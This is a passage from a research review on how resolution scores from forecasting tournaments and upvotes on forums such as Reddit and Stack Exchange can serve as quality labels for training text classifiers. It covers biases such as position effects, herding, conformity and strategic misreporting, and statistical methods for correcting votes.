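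Karvetski and colleagues described the text in much more detail. Their data came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They took each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question and dropped those under ten words, which left 55,463 rationales with their forecasts. To compare forecasters, they used 1,770 records, each covering one season for one person who wrote rationales on at least ten questions that season.

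Before the main analysis, the researchers described sixty reasoning patterns and, for most of them, predicted whether the pattern would correlate with higher or lower accuracy. "Statistical Reasoning", for example, means using past cases or data to reach the forecast, and "Simplification Bias" means reducing a complex situation to a simple one. GPT-4o scored every rationale on all sixty patterns from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), for about $400 in total. A regression then combined the scores into one number, with weights chosen to predict accuracy on forecasts outside its training data.

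This combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters. Older methods, based mainly on word lists and measures of complexity, reached 0.06 and 0.39. The new score accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance in accuracy between forecasts and 26 per cent of that between forecasters. Much of the gap between these two figures is due to luck, which averages out over a season.

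The larger correlation doesn't show that author labels are better for judging documents. In a later comparison, a rationale's own score correlated at 0.16 with the accuracy of its forecast, while the average score of everything its author wrote that season correlated at only 0.11. The individual text evidently contains information that is lost in the author's average.

Of the 23 patterns that clearly correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 did so in the predicted direction, as did 34 of the 36 that clearly correlated with the accuracy of individual forecasters. Accuracy tended to be lower when forecasters relied on gut feeling, sought only confirming evidence or expressed extreme confidence in their rationales, and higher when they cited concrete facts or paid attention to timing.

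The pattern with the largest positive weight was whether the rationale fits the stated probability. GPT-4o's input included that probability, along with the question and the date. Ordinary web pages don't have such a number, so part of this method wouldn't carry over to them. The researchers dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of rationales, including one on the credibility of sources. Outcome scores can't be used to measure the value of a virtue that forecasters rarely display in writing.

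The combined score was better at detecting weak forecasts than at finding excellent ones. When the researchers sorted the rationales into nine equal groups by score, accuracy relative to the crowd rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third. It rose by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three. Among forecasters, accuracy kept rising in higher groups, but the largest rise was again at the bottom. The score would therefore suit a filter that removes the worst documents, but these results give much less support for repeating the highest-scoring ones, as the developers of Olmo 3 did with their quality tiers.

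Karvetski and colleagues trained the regression on one season and tested it on the next. The combined score predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better (average correlation 0.16) than the author's accuracy in the previous season did (0.13). For the accuracy of forecasters, past accuracy was clearly the best predictor (0.70), followed by the size of a person's updates (0.57) and the combined score (0.55). Forecasting skill seems to be fairly stable, which is encouraging for author labels. But people also did better on the accuracy measure if they answered more questions, so some of the stability may be in how active they were.

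The researchers then tried to improve the crowd's forecast by keeping only the most promising 10 or 20 of the first 30 forecasts on a question. Selecting by past accuracy or by an author's average text score helped most clearly. The scores of individual rationales helped little, which is consistent with their weakness at identifying the best forecasts.

### Human ratings of the same kind of text

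In the tournament's last season, forecasters on a parallel platform who had already answered the same questions rated selected rationales for usefulness from 1 to 5, following a checklist of sound forecasting methods. Karvetski and colleagues analysed the 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings. They repeated the analysis on a later study of team forecasting, in which participants rated how helpful rationales were for updating their own forecasts. The table shows correlations with accuracy.

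| Data | Unit | Combined marker score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 5,190 forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Tournament | 141 forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Later study | 42,809 forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Later study | 2,221 forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

In the tournament, the raters favoured long rationales. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated at 0.62 with its average rating but at −0.03 with its accuracy. The raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign of a poor forecast when the patterns were considered together. They often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.24 between pairs of raters. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.59 when they scored the sixty patterns, although scoring a defined pattern is easier than judging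 overall usefulness.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the raters because they saw the rationale without the forecast probability. They couldn't tell when a writer had listed strong doubts and then forecast 98 per cent.

Length also matters when choosing whether to label single rationales or their authors. It was unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts in the full dataset, but its correlation with forecasters' accuracy was 0.24. Labeling authors by their accuracy could therefore teach a classifier to rely on length, a problem that labels on single rationales largely avoid.

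The later study also tests whether GPT-4o had simply remembered the events of 2011 to 2015. Its questions resolved in summer 2025, after the model's training data ended in October 2023. New forecasters gave ranges for numerical quantities instead of probabilities of "yes". Karvetski and colleagues applied the regression without retraining it, and the correlations were only slightly lower than in the full tournament data, at 0.16 rather than 0.19 for forecasts and 0.46 rather than 0.51 for forecasters.

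On single forecasts in this study, the human ratings did slightly better than the markers, and they distinguished good forecasts from middling ones as well as bad from middling. So the raters' poor result in the tournament doesn't hold for human readers in general, and may reflect the checklist or the particular raters. Length was again the strongest correlate of the single-forecast ratings, at 0.53.

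These four studies are the closest existing test of the link between resolution scores and a reading of the text. All of them are about forecasting, and their main results are correlations. Writers may also leave out their real reasons or invent better ones afterwards. In an experiment within the tournament, randomly assigned training in probability raised the scores for statistical reasoning and use of facts, which is some evidence that the markers respond to reasoning.

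The method suggests a way to combine two sources of labels. A language model applies a rubric, and the outcomes determine how much each item counts. This guards against a rubric that rewards length or polish for its own sake, at least on subjects where outcomes exist.

### What the scores reward besides reasoning

Forecasters choose which questions to answer, and scoring rules can influence that choice. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 who wants to protect it should skip every question whose probability lies between 20 and 80 per cent, even if she knows the exact probability. Standardising scores within each question removes the reward for picking easy questions, but it can't supply the rationales that forecasters didn't write for the uncertain ones, where weighing the evidence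 matters most.

Scoring forecasters relative to the crowd creates a different gap. If the crowd gives an event a 5 per cent chance, a forecaster who is certain it won't happen can improve on the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. If the platform rewards her average improvement, she has little reason to answer the question.

Forecasters can also score well by copying the crowd. If three people forecast 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their Brier scores average 0.31 whether or not the event happens, while someone who copies their mean forecast of 0.5 gets a better score of 0.25. Sempere and Lawsen prove that the mean forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. One of them, then among the top 50 on Metaculus, thought that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community median on every question.

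A rationale that only endorses the consensus can earn a good label. Comparing each forecast with the crowd's corrects for this, since a copied forecast gets zero. The season-long measure for authors doesn't correct for it, because it compares them with the average forecaster. In the regression for authors, a marker for agreement with teammates had one of the three largest positive weights. That could mean good forecasters learn from others, or just that agreeing is a safe way to score well.

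Confident language is another problem, because it is often right on easy questions. If an event has a 98 per cent chance, a forecast of 100 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.020, while a forecast of 90 per cent has a worse one of 0.026. A rationale containing "This is obviously going to happen" therefore gets a better label than one that discusses unlikely obstacles at length. The label is fair on such a question, but a classifier that learns to score the phrase highly will also do so on web pages about disputed matters, where the same certainty is a fault. Leaving out questions on which the crowd was nearly certain should reduce this effect, though no one seems to have tested this on a virtue classifier.

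The training text also covers a narrow range of topics. The tournament covered world politics, economics and security, and the Good Judgment Open questions that Zong and colleagues studied were geopolitical. Arguments about what is right, what a poem means or what caused a past event rarely have a resolution date.

Most rationales are also short. The median in the tournament was 35 words, even after the researchers had removed many shorter ones. About 175,000 of the original 424,764 rationales consisted of one of ten stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast". A classifier trained on such texts would learn little about how a long article introduces an objection and answers it several pages later.

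### Hidden reasoning and distorted forecasts

Competition gives forecasters a reason to keep their best arguments to themselves, since rivals can use them. Sempere and Lawsen found in 2021 that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open had blank comments. On Metaculus, nine of the top ten forecasters had commented on between 0.7 and 21 per cent of the questions they answered, and the tenth on 60 per cent. One top-ten forecaster reported starting to comment less, especially in tournaments with prize money. So the labelled text may under-represent some of the best reasoners.

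Forecasters could also publish misleading reasons. Sempere and Lawsen didn't consider this urgent on forecasting platforms, but they described fake polls that confused bettors on PredictIt, a political betting market. After one fake poll about a Senate race, the price of a share in the incumbent's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63.

Prizes for rank can lead forecasters to misreport their probabilities. Under a proper score, honest forecasts give the best expected score, but a contestant who wants to finish in the top three may do better by gambling. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster in a five-question tournament against 30 others. She finished in the top three 13.5 per cent of the time when she reported honestly and 17.3 per cent of the time when she distorted her forecasts on two questions. With about ten questions or more, distorting one of them helped much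 less.

Longer contests don't always make forecasters report honestly. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, analyse contests in which only the highest total score wins. Weak forecasters gain by exaggerating, because they need luck to win. A forecaster who is far ahead gains by understating her confidence. In one example, she knows that each event's likelier outcome has a 90 per cent chance, while her rivals know nothing and say 50 per cent. With 32 or more events, she is more likely to win if she says 70 per cent instead of 90, because this makes her total less variable and protects her lead. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they can win and are unsure enough about each other's forecasts.

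Sometimes the scoring rule is flawed. In 2021, Good Judgment Open and related platforms averaged the Brier score over the time a question was open and multiplied it by the share of that time the forecaster had a live forecast. When a question resolved early, the total time was shorter, so forecasts made in the first days counted for much more. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in two weeks, and the question otherwise resolves "no" after a year. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that a forecast of 74 per cent for the first two weeks gives the best expected score.

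These distortions are a problem for a virtue classifier because the forecast a writer enters may not match her reasoning. She may give honest reasons for a 10 per cent chance, enter 74 per cent, and receive a label that has little to do with what she wrote.

Some remedies change the rules. After the first round of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, the organisers required at least three comments from each participant. This produces more text, but a forecaster who must comment may not reveal anything valuable. Sempere and Lawsen also propose a corrected version of the time-weighted score, in which lower scores are better. In one of their examples, exaggerated forecasts score 0.182 and honest ones 0.193 under the faulty rule. The corrected rule reverses the ranking, with exaggerated forecasts scoring 0.160 and honest ones 0.154.

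*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes two ways to choose a single prize winner while keeping honest reporting optimal. One gives the most accurate forecaster a higher chance of winning than anyone else. The other selects the best forecaster with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of events grows, provided that information about one event doesn't change forecasters' beliefs about the others.

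Changing the rules of future tournaments doesn't fix data from past ones. An engineer working with past data could leave out short contests with prizes for the top few places, and rescore the original forecasts with a proper scoring rule. Rescoring would correct the scores of honest forecasts, but it wouldn't fix forecasts that people had already distorted.

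## Upvotes and what moves them besides quality

Things other than quality influence each step in how a comment gains upvotes. A reader has to see the comment, read it, form a judgement and bother to vote. Voting takes one click, and the voter doesn't have to give a reason. The platform then uses the votes to reorder the page, which changes how many people see the comment next.

| Step | What moves it besides quality |
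|---|---|
| Exposure | Place on the page, time of posting, traffic in the thread |
| Reading | Headline, length, the reader's patience |
| Judgement | The score already shown (herding), agreement with the reader's views (conformity bias), humour |
| Voting | Who bothers to vote, fake votes |
| Re-ranking | Earlier votes, including lucky and fake ones |

### Exposure and reading

Suppose two comments are equally good, so that 5 per cent of the people who see either one will upvote it. One of them gets a lucky early vote and moves to the top of the page. Of the next 1,000 visitors, 800 see the top comment and 200 scroll down to the other. The first gains 40 votes and the second gains 10. Even if the second comment were better and 10 per cent of its readers upvoted it, it would gain only 20.

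Readers favour posts near the top of the page. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) recorded a year of clicks and votes by 309 Reddit users who volunteered to install a browser extension. The users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. Their browsing also dropped sharply after the 25th post, where Reddit's page ended by default.

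The Reddit users in the study rated 73 per cent of the 41,540 posts they voted on without first opening the content or the comments. Some of these posts were presumably jokes or pictures that a user could judge from the list. But karma on a link to an article, which OpenAI used to choose training pages for GPT-2, may often reflect only the headline. This should be less of a problem for votes on comments, because Reddit usually shows a comment's text beside the voting buttons.

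Most readers don't vote. About half of the volunteers voted in fewer than 1 per cent of their recorded interactions. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), a study of artificial votes on Reddit, estimates that 0.25 per cent of daily visitors vote on the items they view. A score therefore comes from a small group whose tastes may differ from other readers'.

### Position and quality

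Position bias means a text gets extra votes because of where it appears on the page. Measuring it requires comparing the same answers in different positions. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, did this with questions from Stack Exchange's forum for English learners. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to choose the most correct answer to each of ten questions. Each question came with either two or eight answers.

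One group, with usable data from 270 workers, saw the answers in random order and without scores. The other group, with 228, saw a score beside each answer, and the answers ran from highest score to lowest. The researchers told them that the scores showed how many people had chosen each answer before, but the scores were random numbers, so the order was random for both groups.

When workers saw the answers' scores, they chose from the top half of the list 58 per cent of the time with two answers and 68 per cent with eight. If position had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. Workers who saw no scores also favoured the top of the eight-answer list, though less strongly. With two answers and no scores, they preferred the second, and Burghardt and colleagues couldn't explain why.

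After the researchers accounted for position, the size of the false score had no clear effect on the workers' choices. The highest score was always at the top, so this doesn't prove that readers ignore scores. Seeing scores may have made workers trust the order of the list. It also drew their attention towards the top, since they moved the mouse over later answers about 5 per cent less when scores were visible.

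Burghardt and colleagues also studied real votes, using a change in how Stack Exchange ordered answers with equal scores. The site listed them from oldest to newest until August 2009, and in random order after that. The researchers compared votes on pairs of tied answers before and after the change. They focused on Stack Overflow, the network's programming site, with about 200,000 votes from before the change and 2.8 million from after it. The older answer was up to 30 per cent more likely to get the vote when it always came first than when the order was random. The advantage of coming first grew with the number of answers on the page.

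The full effect of swapping two answers is larger than 30 per cent. With 15 answers on the page, the older of two tied answers got about 45 per cent of the pair's votes when it came first and 35 per cent when the order was random. Random order puts it first half the time, so it must have received about 25 per cent when it came second, which means that moving up one place nearly doubled its share.

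Burghardt and colleagues also compared their experiment with ordinary voting on Stack Exchange's non-technical forums, where the order of answers reflects earlier votes and so, presumably, quality to some extent. With two answers on the page, the top one received almost the same share of votes as in the experiment, where the order was unrelated to quality. They conclude that position usually seems to matter more than quality. The similar percentages are weak evidence for this, because the experiment's paid workers and the forum users may weigh position and quality differently and still produce the same totals. With eight answers, the forum users favoured the top answer more strongly than the workers did, so quality may have had some influence.

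The experiment also provides evidence that workers responded to something in the answers themselves, although it could have been length or a confident tone as well as accuracy. The researchers averaged the popularity of each question's two oldest answers over all the positions in which they appeared. Answers that were popular when workers saw two answers also tended to be popular when they saw eight, with a rank correlation of 0.58 without scores and 0.74 with them.

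### Herding

Herding is voting that follows the votes already shown. It is hard to detect in ordinary data, since a comment with a high score may keep attracting votes because it is good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, solved this problem by assigning first votes at random on a news discussion site. According to MIT News, the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments. Some comments started with a false upvote, some started with a false downvote, and others served as a control group.

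The first person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it than the first person to see a control comment. If 50 in 1,000 first viewers would normally upvote, 66 would do so after a false upvote. Later readers didn't correct the error, and these comments ended with ratings 25 per cent higher on average than the control comments.

False downvotes had no clear effect on final ratings. In a blog post, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor explains that some readers followed the downvote while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out. He also reports that the false votes led more people to vote, but that there was little sign they attracted a different type of voter. At least part of the effect therefore came from changed opinions.

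*Meta*, a forum post about the experiment, points out that the site didn't sort comments by popularity. A false vote couldn't move a comment up the page, so the result measures how readers reacted to the score itself.

On Reddit, a vote can also change where a post appears. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* reports that a single random upvote raised the average score of Reddit posts, and that a single random downvote lowered it. The downvote result differs from Muchnik's, possibly because a downvoted post sinks to where fewer people see it and can correct the vote. But a downvote didn't reduce a post's chance of reaching a very high score. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), which describes larger experiments on 93,019 posts and 128,316 comments, also names Reddit's score-based ranking as an important difference from the site in Muchnik's study.

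On Stack Overflow, an upvote also rewards the author. In *Good Question!* (2026), a study that assigned upvotes to questions at random, the median user had 15 reputation points, and one upvote added 10. A random upvote on such a site both encourages the author and makes the question more visible, so the experimenter can't easily tell which effect caused a later change.

A lucky first vote adds mostly random noise to a training label, which more data can overcome. But early voters may not be typical readers. If a forum's most active members vote first and share an opinion, herding will amplify that opinion, and collecting more threads from the same forum won't remove the bias.

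Herding also depends on the subject. Muchnik and colleagues found it in politics, in culture and society, and in business, but couldn't detect it in economics, IT, fun or general news. Votes may therefore be especially unreliable on some of the contested subjects where labels for honest reasoning would be most useful.

### What communities reward

Conformity bias is voters' tendency to reward comments that say what the community already believes. It would persist even if a site hid every score and showed comments in random order, because it comes from the voters' own judgement. Voters also enforce community tastes that have little to do with belief.

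In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2026) studied 16,000 comments from 80 Reddit forums, each in roughly the top 5 per cent of its forum by score. They took 100 comments per forum from 2016 and 100 from 2022. GPT-4o read each comment, the one it replied to and a description of the forum, then named up to three traits that might explain the votes. The researchers then grouped similar traits.

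Humour appeared in all 80 forums in 2016 and in all but r/legaladvice in 2022. GPT-4o found it in about half of the comments from 2016 and a third of those from 2022. Relatability was almost as widespread. Accuracy appeared in no more than 20 forums in 2016 and between 20 and 60 in 2022.

Some traits of popular comments followed local rules. Both r/legaladvice and r/science discourage personal anecdotes, and a personal perspective wasn't among the traits found in either. Preferences about length also vary between forums. In each of the 80 forums, GPT-4o described some of the popular comments from 2016 as concise. On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, longer comments seem to do better. *Should you write longer comments?* reports that all ten users examined got higher average ratings on their comments of more than 1,000 characters than on their shorter ones. Longer comments may also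 contain better arguments, but a classifier trained on one forum could still learn a preference about length that fails on another.

The list of traits describes only popular comments, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with unpopular ones. GPT-4o received no low-scoring comments in this part of the study, and those may have been just as funny. Two people who checked 160 comments also found that only 77 per cent of the traits GPT-4o identified were really there.

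GPT-4o identified no good reason to upvote 135 of the 16,000 comments, although members of these forums had voted them close to the top. The most common explanation it gave was offensive or derogatory language, in 58 cases, followed by personal attacks, in 25.

In a separate test, Goyal and colleagues compared comments with high and low scores. They used existing classifiers to measure how supportive and polite each comment was and how much agreement it expressed, then combined the three measures. By this combined measure, friendlier comments were less likely to be highly upvoted in 76 per cent of forums with a statistically clear result in 2016, and in 82 per cent in 2022. But in r/science in 2016, friendlier comments were much more likely to be highly upvoted.

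So a classifier trained on votes won't necessarily learn to reward politeness. The result is weaker evidence about conformity, because expressing agreement in a reply is different from holding the forum's majority view. A sarcastic reply to an unpopular comment, for example, disagrees with that comment but can still express what most of the forum thinks.

### Separating approval from agreement

LessWrong tries to reduce conformity bias by letting readers vote separately on whether they approve of a comment and want to see more like it, and on whether they agree with it. Only the approval vote affects the author's karma and the order of comments. Supporters of the change had argued that many people upvoted only what they agreed with, which gave an advantage to arguments for conclusions that most readers already held.

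When a site offers only one vote, a reader who admires a comment's reasoning but rejects its conclusion has to decide which matters more. Separate votes for approval and agreement let her record both judgments. Comments with high approval and low agreement are valuable to an engineer because they are likely examples of the careful dissent that ordinary votes tend to bury. Low approval with high agreement may indicate a popular opinion that is badly argued.

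Such comments seem to be uncommon. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site that adopted the same system for its comment threads, the two totals were strongly related in the first year. Some of this may be conformity bias, if readers think better of a comment because they agree with it. But readers may also give true claims both kinds of vote on their merits, and a comment that more people see will collect more of both. This difference in visibility exaggerates the link between raw totals. Comparing the share of voters who approve with the share who agree would reduce the distortion.

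The labels also depend on how people understand the buttons. Some LessWrong users took "agree" to mean that a comment was true, while others doubted that people would use it that way. Some disliked making two judgements and expected to ignore the second button. On both sites, experienced users can cast votes that count for more, so a total of 20 doesn't mean that 20 people approved. Even so, the agreement vote gives an engineer direct evidence about a confounder that most platforms combine with other judgements in a single score.

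### Votes and secure code

Researchers can compare votes with correctness in computer security, because experts can often tell whether code is safe. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) examined Stack Overflow answers containing Java code for tasks such as encryption. They chose code that appeared in similar form at least twice, then labelled it by hand using a list of known faults, such as outdated encryption methods. They counted an answer as insecure if any of its labelled code was insecure, which gave 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

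| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 785 | 644 |
| Mean score | 5 | 14 |
| Mean views of the thread | 18,713 | 36,508 |

A rank-based test found no difference in scores between secure and insecure answers (p = 0.97), although the insecure answers had a higher mean score. In a randomly chosen pair of one secure and one insecure answer, the insecure one would score higher about half the time. A few very popular insecure answers probably raised the mean. The votes in this sample are therefore close to useless as a security label for a classifier.

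Exposure explains part of the difference in mean scores, since the insecure answers were in threads with nearly twice as many views. Dividing each mean score by the mean number of views gives 2.7 points per 10,000 views for secure answers and 3.8 for insecure ones, which lowers the insecure-to-secure ratio from 2.8 to 1.4. This correction is rough because views are counted for the whole thread, and a popular answer may itself have attracted some of them.

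Age may explain a little more, since older answers have had longer to collect votes. Insecure answers were older on average, but only very slightly. Several insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 also used methods that researchers did not show to be broken until 2011 or 2012, so some early voters may have been right by the standards of the time.

Chen and colleagues also point to convenience. A programmer whose application can't make a secure connection may find code that accepts every security certificate without checking it. This code gets rid of the error by removing the protection. The programmer can see at once that it works, but may never learn that it is unsafe. Of 505 answers about secure connections, 355 were insecure.

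The largest group of near-identical insecure code appeared in 32 answers. Only one of the 32 warned readers not to use the code in a finished product, and six others had a comment mentioning the weakness. A virtue classifier should score the answer with the warning higher, because its author was open about the code's limits. Votes for a quick fix provide little training signal for this.

Users' reputations were slightly more informative than the votes. Of the 208 answers by users with at least 20,000 reputation points, 34 per cent were insecure, compared with 45 per cent of all answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of these users earned their points on subjects other than security.

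### Fake votes and farmed karma

The random-vote experiments also suggest that a dishonest user can gain more from a second account than the single vote it casts, if one false upvote raises a comment's final rating by 25 per cent on average. In a vote ring, several people or accounts vote for each other's posts, and *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* warns that several artificial votes would probably strengthen herding, though the experiment tested only one at a time.

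A few fake votes matter most near a threshold. Many Reddit comments stay at their starting score of 1, and two more votes would bring such a comment to Dolma's threshold of 3. Ranking comments within each thread doesn't solve the problem, because two votes can also decide which comment comes first in a quiet thread.

Karma farming means posting to collect points, and it doesn't require fake votes. Chen and colleagues found 109 Stack Overflow users who had reused the same code in answers to different questions. Of 103 sampled pairs of such answers, 46 didn't directly answer the questions. The researchers think some of these users copied code to earn points, since each upvote on an answer gave its author 10. They found no sign that anyone was deliberately spreading insecure code. One user with a reputation of 17,700 had posted nine insecure pieces of code, apparently without knowing they were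 insecure.

Language models presumably make karma farming cheaper, because they can write short, relatable jokes for many accounts at almost no cost. Goyal and colleagues found that humour and relatability were the most widespread traits in popular comments. The votes on these machine-written jokes may be sincere, so removing every fake vote would still leave misleading labels. A classifier trained on them would partly learn which machine-written comments please Reddit users.

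None of these experiments estimates how many votes are fake or how many popular comments come from machines, so the size of the problem in recent data is uncertain. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset avoids most machine-written text because it includes only posts from before 2023. An engineer who wants newer text could give less weight to new accounts and to groups of accounts that repeatedly vote together, but public data rarely shows who cast each vote.

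### What votes may still identify

Votes are probably more useful for finding very bad text than for ranking good text, as the results of Jaech and colleagues suggest. Most readers can recognize spam, insults and replies that ignore the question without checking a source or knowing the subject. Chen and colleagues describe a user who pasted code under a question without reading it and ended with a score of −1.

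A negative score is more informative when many people have seen the text, because one hostile reader can't then determine the result. The forum also matters. A heavily downvoted answer on a technical site is often wrong or irrelevant, but a heavily downvoted comment on a political forum may simply be unpopular. Removing the lowest-scoring comments would discard mostly poor answers from the technical site, but it might discard much of the dissent from the political forum.

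High scores need more caution. A reply that rises from the bottom of a busy page starts with less exposure, so its votes are stronger evidence about its text than the same number would be for a reply that started at the top. Using that difference requires [statistical corrections](#) for position and herding, and a record of where the reply stood when people voted.

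## Correcting votes for herding, position and shared opinion

Three statistical methods can remove some of these distortions from votes already cast. Instrumental variables and counterfactual voting adjustment deal with position and herding, while bridging deals with shared opinion.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental variables | Times of answers and votes, authors' records | An answer's timing affects later votes only through early votes and position | Average size of each bias on a site | Slower answers may be better answers |
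| Counterfactual voting adjustment | Every vote, in order | Length is the only other thing that affects both an answer's standing and its next vote | A quality estimate for each answer | Popular opinions count as quality |
| Bridging | Who rated which text | Approval from people who usually disagree is a sign of merit | A score for each text with viewpoint removed | Bland texts and shared errors score well |

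### Instrumental variables

Without a measure of quality, an ordinary regression can't show whether later votes agree with early ones because of herding or because the answer is good.

An instrumental variable, or instrument, changes the suspected cause without affecting the outcome in any other way. Economists use instruments to estimate how education affects earnings, which is difficult because able people tend to get more schooling and might earn more anyway. Living near a college makes people more likely to attend one, but presumably doesn't raise their pay in any other way. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of education from the differences in schooling that come from distance.

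Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, applied the method to about 1.9 million answers from three Stack Exchange sites. As instruments for early votes and position, they used the delay between question and answer and the answer's place in the order of arrival. A prompt answer has more time to collect early votes, which move it up the page. The researchers argue that arriving second or third has no further effect once this early period is over.

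The calculation first predicts each answer's early votes and position from its timing, with the author's reputation as a rough control for expertise. It then estimates how later votes depend on those predictions. If timing is unrelated to quality, differences in quality can't distort the result.

The table gives the estimated effects when the early period covers the first 5 per cent of votes on a question's answers.

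| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instruments | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User (computing) | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

The ordinary regression gives an estimate of herding about twice as large as the instrumental-variable estimate, because it attributes some of the effect of quality to early votes. It also gives a smaller effect of position on all three sites, though the difference is slight for mathematics. Dev and colleagues number the top answer 1, so a positive position figure means an advantage for the top only if they reversed the scale in the regression, as they presumably did.

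They estimated the effect of authors' reputations separately. As an instrument, they used the popularity of the questions an author had already answered, since popular questions bring more votes whatever the author's ability. They rejected the number of past answers as an instrument because practice might improve an author's writing. Gold badges, the site's rarest awards, raised votes by 1.6 to 2.2 times as much as an ordinary regression suggested. Their effect was two to three times that of silver or bronze badges, while the numerical reputation score had only a small effect.

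The data can show whether an instrument changes the suspected cause, but the other conditions depend on argument. A result from the English site casts doubt on those conditions. The estimated effect of gold badges was 0.71 when the instrument was total views of the author's past questions and 0.54 when it was the number of users who had marked those questions as favourites, each with a margin of error of about 0.01. If both instruments were valid and badges had the same effect everywhere, the estimates should be nearly equal.

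Timing may also be related to quality, since careful answers may arrive late and late writers can learn from earlier answers. If late answers are better, they will gain later votes on merit despite having few early ones, and the method will underestimate herding. Controlling for the author's reputation doesn't account for the time spent on a particular answer.

Even with valid instruments, the estimated effects are averages for the whole site. Subtracting them from each answer's later votes would correct too much in some threads and too little in others.

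### Counterfactual voting adjustment

In *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) instead estimate the quality of each answer. They argue that the earlier study couldn't separate herding from position, although its joint model was designed to do so.

Their method estimates how people would have voted if an answer had appeared at a different place on the page with different votes beside it. It requires the full sequence of votes to reconstruct the answer's rank and vote totals at each vote. Final scores like those in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset aren't enough.

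The model predicts whether a vote will be positive:

log-odds of an upvote = *q* + *λR* + *νL* + *β* ÷ (1 + *D*)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of an upvote and the chance of a downvote. *R* is the share of earlier votes that were positive, *L* is the answer's relative length, and *D* is its rank on the page, with 1 at the top. The model estimates one *λ* for herding and one *β* for position in each community, a length effect *ν* for each question, and a quality *q* for each answer. The position term is *β*/2 at the top, *β*/3 in second place and *β*/10 in ninth, so most of the position effect is lost in the first few places.

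Suppose that *λ* is 1, *β* is 2 and length has no effect. The first answer is at the top, 90 per cent of its earlier votes were positive, and its next vote has an 80 per cent chance of being positive. The second is in fourth place, half of its earlier votes were positive, and its next vote has a 75 per cent chance of being positive. Solving the equation gives *q* = −0.51 for the first answer and 0.20 for the second. If both were at the top and half of each answer's earlier votes were positive, their chances of a positive next vote would be 73 and 85 per cent, so the second answer is better by this measure.

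Liu and colleagues compute an answer's final score by averaging its predicted votes over the ranks and earlier votes found across all questions, so every score reflects the same mix of conditions.

The order of votes can affect an answer's estimated quality even when the totals are equal. In one small demonstration, an answer with three upvotes followed by three downvotes got a lower estimate (−0.146) than one with alternating upvotes and downvotes (−0.118). The first answer's downvotes went against a positive majority, so the model gave them more weight.

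The method assumes that nothing about an answer except its length affects both its standing on the page and how people vote on it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. An author's gold badge could easily affect both, by attracting early votes and then impressing later voters, and the model would count its effect as quality. The model also lacks data on people who read an answer and didn't vote.

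The researchers first tested the method on simulated votes, which they generated with their own voting formula for answers of known quality. They then tested it on real votes, using GPT-4o's assessments of the sentiment of readers' comments and the helpfulness of the answer as two substitutes for true quality. The table uses Kendall's tau to show how well three rankings agreed with each substitute on the politics site. The middle column is for the Chinese Voting Process, an earlier model that corrects for herding but not position.

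| Standard | Raw votes | Chinese Voting Process | Counterfactual adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known quality, simulated votes | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of comments | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o's helpfulness rating | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The simulation shows only that the method works when people vote as the model assumes. On real votes, the adjusted ranking beat both alternatives in about three quarters of the 120 largest communities, but agreement was weak, at most 0.26 in the eight communities reported in detail. The two standards aren't independent, because GPT-4o gave both ratings in the same response and read the comments before rating the answer. On the discussion forum for Code Golf, a site for programming puzzles, raw votes agreed better with both standards than the adjusted ranking did.

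The biases also differed between communities. On mathematics and statistics sites, voters often agreed with the existing majority, but rank influenced them less. Rank mattered more on computing forums such as Ask Ubuntu. On the politics and philosophy sites, conformity was low but rank had a strong effect. Both biases were weak on forums about how the sites are run.

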